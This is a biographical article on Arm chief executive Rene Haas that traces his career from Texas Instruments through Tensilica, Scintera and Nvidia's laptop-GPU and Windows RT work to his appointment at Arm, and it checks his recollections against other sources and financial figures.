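# Rene Haas: his career from Texas Instruments and Nvidia to chief executive of Arm

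## What did Rene Haas study, and where did he work before Nvidia?

Rene Haas (born 1962) is an American engineer. Since February 2022 he has run Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone. He started in 1984 on memory chips in Texas, gradually moved from engineering into sales, worked at two struggling start-ups, and spent seven years at the chip company Nvidia before joining Arm in 2013. On 23 November 2026 Arm announced an agreement with him that runs through 2033, according to TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*. On 1 December he became vice chairman of SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company that owns most of Arm.

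### What Arm sells

Haas was selling something very similar to Arm's product fourteen years before he joined Arm. Arm sells designs for CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose processors that run a device's operating system and programs. Each kind of CPU has an instruction set, a fixed list of basic commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Software written for one instruction set will not run on a chip built for another unless someone translates it. Haas talks of a "graveyard of CPUs", full of good designs that failed because too little software ran on them.

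A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations at once. GPUs were first used for drawing images and are now used for AI. A GPU needs a CPU to manage the rest of the system, and in a phone the two usually share a single chip with several other functions, called a system-on-chip.

For most of its history, Arm sold chip intellectual property (IP) instead of making chips. Chip IP is a finished design for part of a chip, which the customer builds into its own chip. Haas described two versions of this business on the podcast Acquired. Apple licenses only the instruction set and designs its own CPUs to match. Samsung, MediaTek and Amazon, among others, license CPUs that Arm's engineers have already designed. Designing CPUs as Apple does is expensive, since Haas estimates it takes at least 300 or 400 engineers. He said customers who do this still can't add private instructions, because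 software that used them would fail on everybody else's Arm chips.

The customer pays a licence fee at the start for the right to use the design, and later a royalty on each chip it ships. Haas describes the licence fee as a stand-in for the research and development that the customer no longer has to do.

In an invented example, a company pays Arm a $5 million licence fee and a 2% royalty on a chip that sells for $20, or 40 cents a chip. If it ships 50 million chips, Arm collects $20 million in royalties and $25 million in all. If it ships only one million, Arm collects $400,000 in royalties and $5.4 million in all. Royalties overtake the fee only after 12.5 million chips, and a new chip can take years to reach that number, if it ever does. A young licensing company therefore depends on fees. Haas said that licences brought in more than royalties at Arm for many years.

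### Rochester, Clarkson and Texas Instruments

Haas grew up near Rochester, New York, where Xerox was a major employer. His father was a researcher there with about 60 patents, according to 金融界's *英伟达热门接班人雷内·哈斯* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview that Haas gave in October 2026. In the mid-1970s, when Haas would have been about 13, his father took him to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas*, he recalled seeing a graphical interface and an Ethernet network (now the standard way to wire computers together) running there. Haas's memory is the only source for the visit, but the timing fits, because the centre's researchers had both working in the 1970s, years before Xerox brought them to market.

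He then went to Clarkson University, also in upstate New York, and graduated in 1984. *A pattern of preemptive disruption*, Arm's page of executive biographies, lists his degree as a Bachelor of Science in electrical and electronics engineering. But in *Tech Unheard episode 11*, from the Arm podcast he hosts, Haas said that Clarkson offered computer engineering as a major, a mix of hardware and software, and that he "really got into" it. His degree was probably in electrical engineering, with a good deal of computing.

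His first employer was Texas Instruments in Houston, where he moved in June 1984, he said in Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 9*. He said it was then the number one semiconductor company, and its size let him work in the fabs (the factories that make the chips), in design, in product engineering and with customers.

In one of those jobs, he was a product engineer on a 64K DRAM, a memory chip that held about 65,000 bits. A product engineer gets a design that works in principle into mass production by testing chips, tracing failures and raising the share that work.

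Haas says he left after "about three or four years", without really knowing what else the company could have offered him. That would have been in 1987 or 1988. No known document from the time confirms this, and everything else known about his work in Houston also comes from him.

### The undated years: Xerox, NEC and field work

The next decade is the least documented part of his career. An old staff profile on Nvidia's blog, NVIDIA's *Rene Haas*, lists his earlier employers as Texas Instruments, Xerox, NEC and Tensilica. The list appears to be in chronological order, but it has no dates and omits Scintera Networks, where he worked immediately before Nvidia. NEC was a Japanese electronics group with a large chip business. It is unclear what he did at Xerox, where his father also worked.

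The official biographies give few details of Haas's early career. SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2025) dates his career only from January 1999, and Arm's biography covers everything earlier with a phrase about engineering, product development and applications positions "across the semiconductor industry". SoftBank Group's page also mentions applications engineering and product engineering roles, but places them after he joined Arm in 2013. That must be a mistake, since every Arm post it lists is an executive one. None of these biographies gives dates for Xerox or NEC, and the gap between Texas Instruments and 1999 is roughly eleven years.

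During this period, Haas worked as a field applications engineer, a technical specialist whom a chip supplier sends to customers to help them design its parts into their products. The job is half engineering and half sales. On Acquired, he remembered driving between accounts and stopping at pay phones to call the office for messages, many of them useless. Getting a car phone felt like "the ultimate productivity gain". He did not name the employer, but Texas Instruments and NEC both sold chips to outside customers, so one of those two is the better guess. The car phone suggests the late 1980s or early 1990s.

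Haas moved to Silicon Valley in the mid-1990s. He told the Carnegie Mellon audience that he wanted to work for a start-up and "didn't really know what a startup even meant". It took him a few years to join one. His first job with known dates was as a vice president of sales, so he also moved from engineering to sales at some point in this undocumented period.

### Tensilica

That job was at Tensilica, a young company in Santa Clara, California, which he joined in January 1999. Its founder, Chris Rowen, had helped start the processor company MIPS in 1984. By the mid-1990s Rowen expected chips to become more specialised as they grew, and thought each would need a processor fitted to its task. A small firm could not realistically design those one at a time, so Tensilica built a generator, a set of software tools that customers could use to produce their own processors.

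Tensilica first described its product in public two months after Haas arrived. *Tensilica CPU Bends to Designers' Will* (Turley, 1999) explains how it worked. Every customer began with the same small CPU, called Xtensa, which had 78 built-in instructions. If a customer's video-compression program spent most of its time measuring how much two blocks of pixels differed, the customer's engineers could write a short description of a new instruction that did this calculation in a single step. Tensilica's tools then generated the circuitry for it and rebuilt the compiler, debugger and simulator, so that programmers could use the instruction immediately, see where the program was still slow, and repeat the process.

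A new instruction had to finish within one tick of the processor's clock and could work only on values already held inside the processor. Configurable processors were attractive as a compromise between two older methods: circuits wired for one task, which are fast but fixed, and ordinary processors, which are flexible but slower at any particular job. In *Hardware/Software Instruction Set Configurability for System-on-Chip Processors*, Tensilica's own engineers Wang, Killian and colleagues argued that a configurable processor could be as efficient as wired circuits and as flexible as an ordinary processor.

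Haas was therefore selling chip IP on the same terms as Arm, a licence fee plus royalties. Turley reported that licences started at $250,000 and that royalties were negotiable. Rowen later told Aycinena (2012), in *Chris Rowen*, that the company made "pennies, or a dime at most" on each chip. At five cents a chip, a customer would have to ship five million chips before its royalties matched the cheapest licence.

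Turley counted Arm among Tensilica's competitors, along with MIPS, Lexra and ARC. ARC also sold a processor that customers could extend, and it already had more than 30 licensees. Rowen maintained in 2012 that Tensilica did not compete directly with Arm, because a processor built for one kind of task is a different purchase from a general one. Both descriptions seem fair. The two companies sold to the same kind of customer in the same way, but Tensilica's main selling point was that customers could add private instructions, and Arm took the opposite position.

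SoftBank Group lists Haas as vice president of sales at Tensilica, but someone else held the top sales job there, at least by November 2002. Design & Reuse's *Tim Penhale-Jones Joins Tensilica as Director of European Sales*, from that month, quotes Bernie Rosenthal as senior vice president of sales and marketing.

Tensilica's business was good at first. As the internet spread, many companies began designing chips to forward and secure its traffic, and they were natural customers for a processor generator. Then the dot-com bubble burst. "We had to lay off 40% of our people," Haas told the Carnegie Mellon audience. The figure comes only from Haas, and no contemporary report of the layoffs has been found. Tensilica claimed over 130 engineers in Design & Reuse's *Tensilica Concludes Wide-Ranging Licensing and Joint Development Pact With Mindspeed and Conexant*. Forty per cent of that number would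 be more than 50 people, though the count may date from after the cuts.

A collapse on this scale is believable because new licence fees stop almost at once when customers cancel chip projects, and a company as young as Tensilica had few royalties to fall back on.

Tensilica survived and did reasonably well. A June 2005 list of its licensees on Design & Reuse included Cisco, Broadcom and Sony, as well as NEC, where Haas had already worked, and Nvidia, which he was about to join. By 2012 Rowen was citing nearly two billion processors in use. Haas, who had left in 2004, remembers "maybe over a billion". He also thinks that Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, bought the company in 2012, but the purchase closed in April 2013. The errors are small, and he flagged both as guesses, but they are a reason to treat his other unsupported figures, including the 40%, as approximate.

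### Scintera Networks

In August 2004 Haas moved to Scintera Networks, in San Jose, as vice president of sales and marketing. This time he was selling a physical chip. It was for Ethernet, which he had seen as a boy in Palo Alto and which now ran at ten gigabits (ten billion bits) a second.

Many office buildings already had optical fibre of an older type, in which light can take many slightly different paths. Some of the light in each pulse arrives later than the rest, so the pulse smears out. This does no harm at low speeds, but at ten gigabits a second each bit lasts a tenth of a billionth of a second, and neighbouring pulses overlap. Scintera's chip corrected the smearing electronically at the receiving end, so customers didn't have to buy new fibre. In November 2005 the company released a version for a draft industry standard, as Lightwave's *Scintera unveils updated 10GBASE-LRM compliant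 EDC device* (2005) reported. The standard was meant to carry ten-gigabit Ethernet over 220 metres of old fibre.

Haas says things went wrong because "the world was not ready" for networks that fast and "we were running out of money". The first reason holds up, because in the summer of 2006, two years after he joined, Scintera was still waiting for the standard's final approval and its customers had not yet announced their products.

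Scintera's finances are less clear. It had raised $17.7 million by January 2004, according to *Scintera Networks Raises 9.5 Million*. In June 2006, four months before Haas started at Nvidia, it closed another round of $12 million to step up production, according to Hardy (2006) in *Scintera adds funding, executives*. So the company was not out of cash when he left. He may be remembering the months before that round, or may have doubted that $12 million would last long at a firm just starting to manufacture in volume.

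In the 2026 interview, Haas placed both start-ups in the late 1990s and spoke of companies of 20 people. That can only describe Tensilica in its first days, since he did not join Scintera until 2004. He also said that both chief executives, Rowen at Tensilica and Abhijit Phanse at Scintera, were engineers learning the job as they did it for the first time. He said he never thought he could do their job better, because everyone had too much else to do. According to 金融界, he learned in those years that titles, procedures and office politics matter little compared with keeping the company alive.

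By 2006 he had worked at start-ups for more than seven years, "none that had gone anywhere", he told the students, and he wanted an employer he could rely on to pay its staff. He took the meeting when a recruiter for Nvidia called.

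## What did he run at Nvidia between 2006 and 2013?

For most of his seven years at Nvidia, Haas ran the business that sold graphics chips for laptops. By 2012 he was also responsible for the Arm-based chips that Nvidia supplied for Windows tablets, and in 2013 he publicly defended a tablet on which Microsoft took a $900 million write-down.

When Haas joined Nvidia in October 2006, he knew chip design, product engineering and microprocessors, but not graphics. He says he warned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, that he didn't know anything about GPUs. In the Carnegie Mellon conversation that Arm published, Haas recalled Huang replying that Nvidia had invented the GPU, and that Haas must be kidding if he thought Huang needed his help with one. Presumably Huang wanted him for his experience of selling to other companies.

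### His titles

SoftBank Group lists Haas as vice president and general manager of the computing products business unit from October 2006, but Nvidia's own documents from the time describe a narrower job. NVIDIA (2007) called him general manager of the notebook GPU business in May 2007. His title in a June 2008 Nvidia release referred to the "notebook business", and the company still used similar titles in September 2010.

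An October 2012 release gives his computing products title and lists him as a vice president. He probably took on the larger job in the two years before that, and SoftBank's page applies his last title to the whole period. He may have been a vice president earlier, since press releases often leave out rank.

Haas told the Carnegie Mellon students that towards the end of his time at Nvidia he managed all of its Arm-based systems-on-chip, for both mobile and Windows devices. The 2012 release and his 2013 press interviews support the Windows part but don't mention him running phone chips.

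### Selling an extra chip

Laptop makers in those years could build a machine without anything Haas sold. Intel supplied most of the CPUs, and also the chipsets that connect a CPU to the rest of the machine, which had basic graphics built in. A discrete GPU, or separate graphics chip, added cost and used more power. In early 2010 only about 30% of laptops had one, roughly half the rate for desktops, according to *NVIDIA Optimus technology* (Sandhu, 2010). Nvidia shared that 30% with AMD.

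Haas had to persuade laptop makers to buy Nvidia's chips for tasks that built-in graphics did badly. The GeForce 8M chips he launched in May 2007 could run games written for DirectX 10, then Microsoft's newest graphics software, and could take over all the decoding of high-definition films from the CPU. One of the first customers was the European PC business of NEC, his former employer. The next generation, a year later, was due to appear in more than a hundred laptop models.

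He was also selling Nvidia's own alternative to Intel's built-in graphics. *NVIDIA rolls out 13 new mobile GPUs* (Sandhu, 2008) reported that at the June 2008 launch he presented two motherboard graphics processors that worked with Intel or AMD CPUs. They supported HybridPower, an early Nvidia method of switching off the discrete GPU when the laptop didn't need it.

### Optimus

Optimus, which Nvidia announced in February 2010, did the same job using Intel's graphics. A discrete GPU draws power even when idle, so someone who played games for an hour in the evening had shorter battery life all day. Some laptops already had both kinds of graphics, but the user generally had to switch between them. Optimus chose between them automatically for each program.

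Optimus automatically sent work to the Nvidia chip when the user opened a 3D game, played a video or ran a program that used the GPU for calculation. For web browsing and email, it used Intel's graphics and cut the power to the Nvidia chip.

NVIDIA (2010) claimed that this extended battery life by "up to 2 times" compared with similar laptops that had discrete GPUs. Nvidia based the claim on idle power use, which a footnote to the release lists as about 17.6 watts for the comparison system and 8 watts for the Optimus system with its Nvidia chip off. It did not report a battery rundown test for either machine.

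Optimus extends battery life most when the laptop is idle. Suppose two idle laptops each have a 56 watt-hour battery. The one with Optimus would draw 8 watts and last 7 hours, more than twice as long as the one without, which would draw 17.6 watts and last about 3.2 hours. If browsing the web added 10 watts to both, for the screen, the wireless connection and the CPU, the battery would last 3.1 hours with Optimus and 2 hours without, a gain of about half. During a 3D game the Nvidia chip is on in both machines, so Optimus doesn't extend battery life.

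Reviewers still liked Optimus. In September 2010, Nvidia quoted three of them, including one from Tech Report who called it "by far the best switchable graphics solution I've seen" (NVIDIA, 2010). Nvidia chose the quotations, and none includes a battery measurement.

The first five Optimus laptops came from Asus, and Sandhu expected about 50 models by that summer. By September, Acer, Dell, Lenovo, Samsung and Toshiba were also announcing laptops with Nvidia's new GeForce 400M chips, which supported Optimus. The technology removed one of the better reasons for leaving out a discrete GPU, but it is unknown how many extra chips Nvidia sold because of it.

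### The move from Intel chipsets to Arm

Meanwhile, Nvidia was giving up on chipsets for Intel processors. Haas told the story at the All-In Summit in September 2025, which Liang and Wang covered in *Arm CEO Rene Haas recalls Nvidia's bold exit from Intel chip support*. According to the transcript in *Arm CEO Rene Haas on AI* (2026), Nvidia's general managers went to an offsite meeting to present their product plans. By the end of it, Huang had abolished the laptop chipset line and moved 2,000 engineers, a third of Nvidia's roughly 6,000 employees, to chips based on Arm.

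Haas's reason was that Intel kept building more functions into its own chips, which left less and less for an outside chipset maker to sell. With a system-on-chip that used an Arm CPU, Nvidia could supply the whole processor and didn't need Intel.

Haas gave no date for the meeting. He was still presenting graphics for Intel motherboards in June 2008, and Nvidia's work with Microsoft on Windows for Arm began in 2009, so the meeting probably took place around then. He gave the numbers from memory more than a decade later.

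### Windows RT

The largest project of Haas's later years at Nvidia was Windows RT, Microsoft's version of Windows for Arm processors. Windows had long run on x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors. Microsoft wanted to put Windows on thin tablets with long battery life, where Arm's designs were strong, and needed a chip company to help adapt the software.

In October 2012 NVIDIA (2012) said its contribution took three years and "500 man-years of engineering time", an average of about 170 engineers working full time. The chip was Tegra 3, a system-on-chip with a four-core Arm CPU and a 12-core Nvidia GPU. Most of the first Windows RT devices used it, including tablets from Asus and Lenovo and Microsoft's Surface RT, which went on sale on 26 October 2012.

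Panos Panay, who led the Surface team at Microsoft, discussed the project with Haas in an episode of Arm's *Rene Haas in Conversation with Top Leaders*. Panay recalled that Nvidia didn't really have an Arm part when Microsoft chose it as a partner. "Yeah, we had nothing," Haas agreed. Tegra 3 was the third generation of its line, so he probably meant that Nvidia had nothing ready for Windows. Panay also said the tablet shipped 18 or 19 months after Microsoft committed itself. Both men date the start of the project to 2009 or 2010, so those months can cover only the later part of the project.

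The trouble with Surface RT was that it couldn't run existing Windows programs, which were written for x86. It came with a version of Microsoft Office, but for almost everything else its owners depended on new apps from Microsoft's online store. Haas remembers one of the first reviewers he met asking whether the tablet ran iTunes. When he said it didn't, the reviewer closed his notebook. Developers had little reason to write for a machine with so few users, and the lack of programs made it hard to attract more.

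### Defending it in 2013

Windows RT tablets sold very poorly. Manufacturers shipped 200,000 of them in the first quarter of 2013, or 0.4% of all tablets, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Computerworld's *More support for Windows RT, this time from Nvidia*. Haas told Computerworld that Nvidia was "not discouraged by the start" and compared Windows RT to a ballgame in its first inning. He argued that Arm processors already ran every smartphone because they used little energy, and that tablets would come to run on them too. He said Nvidia's next chip, Tegra 4, would appear in "multiple" new Windows RT tablets, but he wouldn't name any.

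Windows RT had no Outlook, the email and calendar program that most offices used. Huang had jokingly begged the "Outlook god" for it in front of financial analysts, but Haas said he didn't think it was essential.

In July Microsoft cut the price of Surface RT by $150. Haas said Nvidia's support "remains at a high level and hasn't changed", Neowin's *NVIDIA* reported. By then Microsoft had added Outlook to a test version of the next update, and Haas called it "a big item for us". He may have changed his mind after using it, or, as a supplier, he may have found it easier to praise Outlook once it was no longer missing.

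In the second quarter, IDC again counted 200,000 tablets, and Microsoft wrote down the value of its Surface RT stock by $900 million. Rama (2013), in *Second-Gen Surface in Works, Nvidia CEO Says*, compared the write-down with $853 million in revenue for the whole financial year, which also included Surface Pro, the more expensive model that ran ordinary Windows programs. Besides the shortage of apps, critics blamed slow processors, high prices and weak marketing.

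Haas could hardly agree with them in public, because Nvidia was still selling Tegra chips for these tablets and was working with Microsoft on a second Surface. An executive at Qualcomm, which also supplied chips for Windows RT, expressed the same faith in it. So the interviews are good evidence of Nvidia's public position but only weak evidence of what Haas privately expected. He left for Arm that October, three months after the price cut.

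### What became of Windows on Arm

Windows RT failed. Microsoft and others kept trying to sell Windows machines with Arm processors, including the Surface Pro X and a series of laptops with Qualcomm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Computex 2026 day one wrap up* (2026). Panay thinks Windows on Arm took about ten years to get right. When Haas asked him what would have made the first Surface succeed, Panay answered "Wait", but added that the later products might never have come if Microsoft had waited.

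Nvidia returned to the field in June 2026 with RTX Spark, a PC chip it developed with the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Surface RT had gone on sale less than 14 years earlier, so the absence was shorter than the 15 years Chen (2026) gives in *Nvidia's RTX Spark reveals Jensen Huang's bigger AI agent fight with Apple*. Microsoft was again among the manufacturers. Its Surface Laptop Ultra took four years to build, according to Moore (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains why the new Surface Laptop Ultra is*.

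The same week, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Haas invited Huang on stage and jokingly gave him an old Surface RT. Notebookcheck's *ARM CEO gifts Nvidia CEO Huang with historic Windows-ARM device* shows them in front of a photograph of the 2012 presentation. Haas had been right in 2013 that Windows on Arm was only beginning, but Nvidia took no part in most of what followed.

### What he says he learned from Huang

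Three or four months after Haas started, Huang asked for a review of the business Haas ran. Haas expected the usual slides and financial tables, with several colleagues there to help him answer questions. Huang had invited only him, and asked why he had brought a computer. Then Huang pointed to a whiteboard and told him to describe the business.

Haas thinks the difficulty of knowing where to begin was the point of the exercise. A manager with 50 slides can answer almost any question without having decided which facts matter, but at a whiteboard he has to decide. Haas says Huang did this with everybody, and says he now does it with his own team at Arm.

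Haas ranks Huang's lesson about strategy highest. Huang told his managers that strategy is "what you do", whatever they might say it is. The general managers came to the offsite meeting with plans, for example, but Nvidia's strategy changed when Huang moved the engineers.

Haas told the Financial Times that Nvidia was organised around projects, so Huang could bypass managers and get an answer directly from any level of the company. Ma (2024), in *Jensen Huang created a unique culture at Nvidia that allows the AI*, quotes Haas describing the benefit as "transparency and speed". When Haas asked in Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 1* how senior managers had come to accept this, Huang replied that he hadn't asked them. He reasoned that a graphics processor, its software and the system around it have to work together, so no single department should control the information about any of them.

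Haas says he also learned to value speed at Nvidia. He believes speed "makes up for a lot of sins", because a company that moves quickly will make mistakes but can also drop a bad project sooner.

Haas recalls this as an admirer, and Nvidia is now one of Arm's important customers, so he has little reason to dwell on what it was like to have a product line cancelled at a planning meeting. But Huang's own account agrees with his on the main point.

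### CUDA and the flat years

Haas remembers CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, as "a solution looking for a problem". Nvidia started it in 2006, the year he arrived. Programmers were used to Intel's processors and saw little reason to learn to write for a GPU. Nvidia went after oil and gas companies first, which Huang confirms. Haas says that in the early days Nvidia did not have neural networks, the basis of today's AI, in mind as a use for CUDA.

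He also thinks Nvidia was lucky that OpenCL, an open language for programming GPUs, didn't catch on. OpenCL might have brought programmers to GPUs sooner, but their programs could then have run on other companies' chips, whereas CUDA programs need an Nvidia GPU.

Haas's products helped CUDA spread, though he doesn't make the connection. NVIDIA (2009) advertised CUDA as a feature of its new laptop chips. Huang argues that CUDA is valuable because several hundred million GPUs can run it, and every laptop with one of the new chips added to that number.

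According to Haas, none of this did much for Nvidia's value at the time. He says the company was worth $20 billion when he started and that its value was "basically flat for seven years", going up and down "a little bit". "A little bit" understates the swings. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Stock Bloodbath* (2008) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 22% in a few hours of late trading on 2 July 2008, to $14.08, after the company warned of a charge of $150 million to $200 million for warranty and repair costs. Nvidia could still have ended the seven years near where it began. Its value looked flat to Haas in 2013, when he decided that Arm probably had the better future.

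## How did he become Arm's chief executive?

Haas became chief executive of Arm on 8 February 2022, the day Nvidia gave up trying to buy it. He had joined in October 2013 in a job with no staff and later ran Arm's sales. From January 2017 he ran its main business, licensing processor designs. Arm credits him with taking those designs beyond phones into data centres and cars. The figures partly support this, though Arm was already aiming at data centres before he took charge.

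### Leaving Nvidia

In the Carnegie Mellon conversation that Arm published, Haas recalled giving Arm "a great long-term projection, probably better than NVIDIA's". He knew Arm well from his work on Nvidia's Arm-based chips. Arm did grow, but Nvidia did better, and by 2020 it was big enough to offer up to $40 billion for Arm.

Haas's first post at Arm was vice president of strategic alliances, which he calls "kind of a made up job". Simon Segars, who had become chief executive three months earlier, and a manager Haas identifies only as Ian told him Arm hadn't really had such a position before. Haas had run a whole business at Nvidia but had no direct reports in this job, which he says was fine with him.

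None of his biographies explains what he did in this job. An alliances executive normally manages relationships with large partners whose products have to work together, as Nvidia's and Microsoft's did on Windows RT, and Arm may have wanted that experience.

### Chief commercial officer

Haas then became chief commercial officer, in charge of sales and marketing worldwide. The job is powerful because Arm depends on licences, and its sales staff negotiate terms that determine what it collects for years.

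Sources disagree on the date of the promotion. SoftBank Group gives January 2015, Arm's biography puts it two years after he joined, and a conference biography from his next job gives October 2015. October is more likely because Antonio Viana, Arm's most senior commercial executive, retired that month, according to Arteris (2016), a chip-design company whose board Viana joined. But Arm's *Annual Report 2015* (2015) also records a new sales structure that year, so Haas may have taken on part of the work in January.

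Viana had also been vice president of sales at Tensilica before he moved to Arm in about 2002. Haas held the same title at Tensilica from 1999, so the two may have worked together.

### SoftBank buys Arm

SoftBank completed its purchase of Arm on 5 September 2016. Arm put the price at $32 billion.

Until then Arm had been a public company whose shareholders expected steady profits. Under SoftBank it could spend far more on research, and Segars (2018), in *Investing for Long-term Growth*, explained why it did. Arm's income in any year comes from designs its engineers finished long before, while its spending pays for designs that will earn money years later. Managers could therefore report almost any profit they liked by choosing how much to spend, and they chose to reinvest most of it. In the year to March 2018 Arm added more than 1,000 people and ended with 5,886, over 80% of them research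 and development engineers.

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, had told Segars to grow Arm as quickly as possible and to put hiring ahead of profit, according to King (2022) in *New Arm CEO faces a long list of challenges*, a Bloomberg report.

### The IP Products Group

In January 2017, four months after the purchase, Haas became president of the IP Products Group (IPG), the division that designed and licensed Arm's processors. He now ran engineering and product development as well as sales and marketing. Segars had held a similar post, president of Arm's IP divisions, before he became chief executive. That made Haas a natural candidate to succeed him, though Haas says he wouldn't have expected it in 2014.

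Arm also had a newer business, the IoT Services Group. IoT stands for the internet of things, meaning everyday objects such as thermostats and electricity meters that connect to a network. IPG licensed the processors inside these objects. The services group's two units, IoT Platform and Treasure Data, sold software for managing the objects and analysing data.

In July 2020 Arm proposed handing both units to SoftBank so it could concentrate on chip designs. Segars argued that SoftBank had more experience with young, fast-growing businesses (Rogerson, 2020, *Arm pulls out of IoT services to focus on core IP*). The proposal would have left Arm with little besides the division Haas ran.

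### Separate designs for phones, data centres and cars

Haas's main change at IPG was to organise it by market. Arm had grown by designing processors for phones, and in 2017 he decided that "one processor platform doesn't fit all", as he put it to Stratechery.

The markets need different things. A phone's processor works in short bursts and has to save battery power. Processors in a data centre are busy all day, with dozens of them on one chip, so they need fast ways to share data. In a car, an unnoticed error could cause a crash, so the processor needs ways to check its own results. Arm could design for each market separately and still use the same basic instruction set, so programmers didn't have to start again for each one.

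Each market got its own general manager. By October 2022 there were four groups, which Haas listed in *Change Drives Innovation* as automotive, client (consumer devices), infrastructure (data centres and networks) and IoT. According to Arm, the first head of infrastructure was Drew Henry, another former Nvidia executive, who ran the group from 2017 to 2019 and oversaw the launch of Neoverse, Arm's family of data-centre processors. Henry therefore deserves some of the credit for Arm's progress in data centres.

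### Testing Arm's claims

When Arm (2022) announced Haas's appointment as chief executive, it said that IPG's investments under him had brought in new customers and put the company on track for record licence revenue, royalties and profits. The figures below come from *Reaping the Returns from Investing for the Long Term* (Segars, 2021), Arm's annual results from May 2022 (Arm, 2022) and its quarterly results from that August (Arm, 2022). The licence figures include some software and services, and those for the last period are derived from Arm's totals.

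| Period | Licence revenue | Royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2021 | down 1.7% | up 16.7% |
| Year to March 2022 | up 61%, to $1.13 billion | up 20%, to $1.54 billion |
| April to June 2022 | down about 13%, to $266 million | up 22%, to $453 million |

The royalties in the first row are a poor measure of Haas's changes. Segars wrote that a new licence brings in no royalties for two or three years, while the customer designs its chip. Most of the growth in the year to March 2021 came from licences that customers had signed in 2017 or earlier. Haas can take some credit for those licences as head of sales, but most of the designs predated his time at IPG.

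Much of the growth also came from phones. Smartphones normally brought in over half of Arm's royalties, and sales of 5G phones were rising much faster than sales of 4G phones had. Arm also gained from the chip shortage of those years, because some factories prioritized chips for phones and network equipment.

Licences are a better test because they bring in money sooner. Arm signed 141 in the year to March 2018, Haas's first full financial year at IPG, and more than 160 in the year to March 2021. The second figure is only about 13% higher than the first, though Segars called it much higher than usual.

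Licence revenue dipped in the year to March 2021, when the pandemic made customers cautious, then jumped by 61% the next year. Part of the jump was delayed income from several large deals, which Segars had said would pay mostly in later years. Over the two years, licence revenue rose by about 58%, or 26% a year. Arm attributed the jump to its wider range of products and to new business models such as Flexible Access, which lets customers try many designs before paying for the ones they use. This explanation is the best evidence in Haas's favour, because he was running both product development and sales when Arm introduced those products and models.

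By mid-2022, royalties were also consistent with Arm's account. They rose 22% from April to June, while the number of chips rose only 7%, so the average royalty per chip rose about 14%. Arm credited its move into markets beyond phones, such as cars and infrastructure, and licences from 2019 and early 2020 would have been generating royalties by then. Some of the increase may have come from higher prices, which had already raised royalties on microcontrollers (small, simple processors for appliances and machines) the year before.

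The new customers Arm named were Alibaba, Ampere and AWS (Amazon's cloud business), which use Arm's designs in data centres, and Bosch, Denso, Mobileye and Telechips, which supply the car industry. They match Haas's strategy well, but Arm didn't say when each one signed or how much it paid. In 2021 Segars still called the number of Arm-based server chips low.

Some of this was under way before Haas ran IPG. In 2014 Arm's board named networking equipment, servers and the internet of things as growth areas, and at a strategy meeting in April 2015 it chose which markets to focus on. Later that year Arm (2015) reported that a major new supplier was shipping Arm-based chips for mobile base stations. Arm (2016) expected chips using ARMv8-A, then the latest version of its instruction set, to gain share in business computing and earn higher royalties.

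Haas was responsible for giving each of these markets its own managers and designs, and for selling the results. He didn't choose most of the markets, and SoftBank funded much of the work by accepting lower profits.

### Nvidia's bid

On 13 September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for up to $40 billion, at most a quarter more than SoftBank had paid four years earlier. SoftBank took a $1.25 billion deposit at signing, which it could keep if the deal failed, according to SoftBank Group's *Termination of Agreement to Sell All Shares in Subsidiary Arm* (2022). King (2022) noted in *Nvidia to withdraw from acquisition of SoftBank’s Arm* that the deal would have been the chip industry's largest.

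Arm's customers objected almost immediately. King reported that Qualcomm, Google, Apple and Samsung were among those worried that Nvidia would restrict their access to Arm's technology. Arm could license designs to companies that competed with each other because it didn't compete with them. Nvidia sold chips, and as Arm's owner it could have given its own engineers the best designs first or charged its rivals more. Those rivals couldn't easily have left, because their software depended on Arm's instruction set.

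According to King, these customers encouraged much of the pressure from governments. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021. On 8 February 2022, NVIDIA and SoftBank Group (2022) called it off because of "significant regulatory challenges". SoftBank kept the deposit and said it would prepare to take Arm public. Huang promised that Nvidia would remain an Arm licensee for decades.

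Haas told Stratechery that if the deal had gone through, he would have run Arm inside Nvidia and worked for Huang again. He began thinking about how Arm would look there and what it could do differently from the previous five or six years. He saw that more computing was moving to the cloud, that AI was starting to matter, and that systems-on-chip were becoming extremely hard to build. When the deal collapsed and Son asked for his vision for Arm, he had already spent a good deal of time thinking about it.

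Haas's account implies that Segars would have stopped running Arm even if Nvidia had bought it. Haas is the only source, and he was speaking about two years later. His account is plausible, though, because he says Nvidia mainly wanted the core business, which he already ran.

Haas has been less consistent about how the bid affected Arm. On the day it ended, he told Bloomberg that Arm had been "in stall mode because of the Nvidia acquisition". When Stratechery asked whether the bid had been useful or had left Arm in limbo, he said "it helped us". Both may be true, since he could plan while employees waited to learn who would own Arm.

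Arm's sales did not stall. Licence revenue rose 61% in a financial year when the bid was pending almost throughout, and Haas said in the same Bloomberg interview that the business had "never been healthier". What stalled was probably morale and decisions that Arm had put off. A new chief executive also has some reason to describe the company he inherits as stalled, because any later progress then looks like his own.

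### The handover from Segars

Arm announced Haas's appointment, effective immediately, on the day the deal ended. Segars, who had been at the company for 30 years, also left the board but stayed for a time as an adviser. He said he couldn't "think of anyone better to lead the company". Son called Haas the right person to speed up Arm's growth as it prepared to return to the stock market.

Arm gave no reason for Segars's departure in its announcement, but King reported that Segars was resigning for personal reasons. The timing suggests some connection with the failed sale, though neither Segars nor Son mentioned one. King pointed out that the job was changing. Segars had been free to report losses while Arm hired, but Haas would have to balance spending against profit before Arm sold shares to the public. Haas said he had already been cutting less important lines of business.

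King's report was mostly about the problems facing Haas, who was 59 and the first American to run Arm. He had to repair relations with the customers who had opposed the deal and keep them from trying alternatives such as RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying for a licence.

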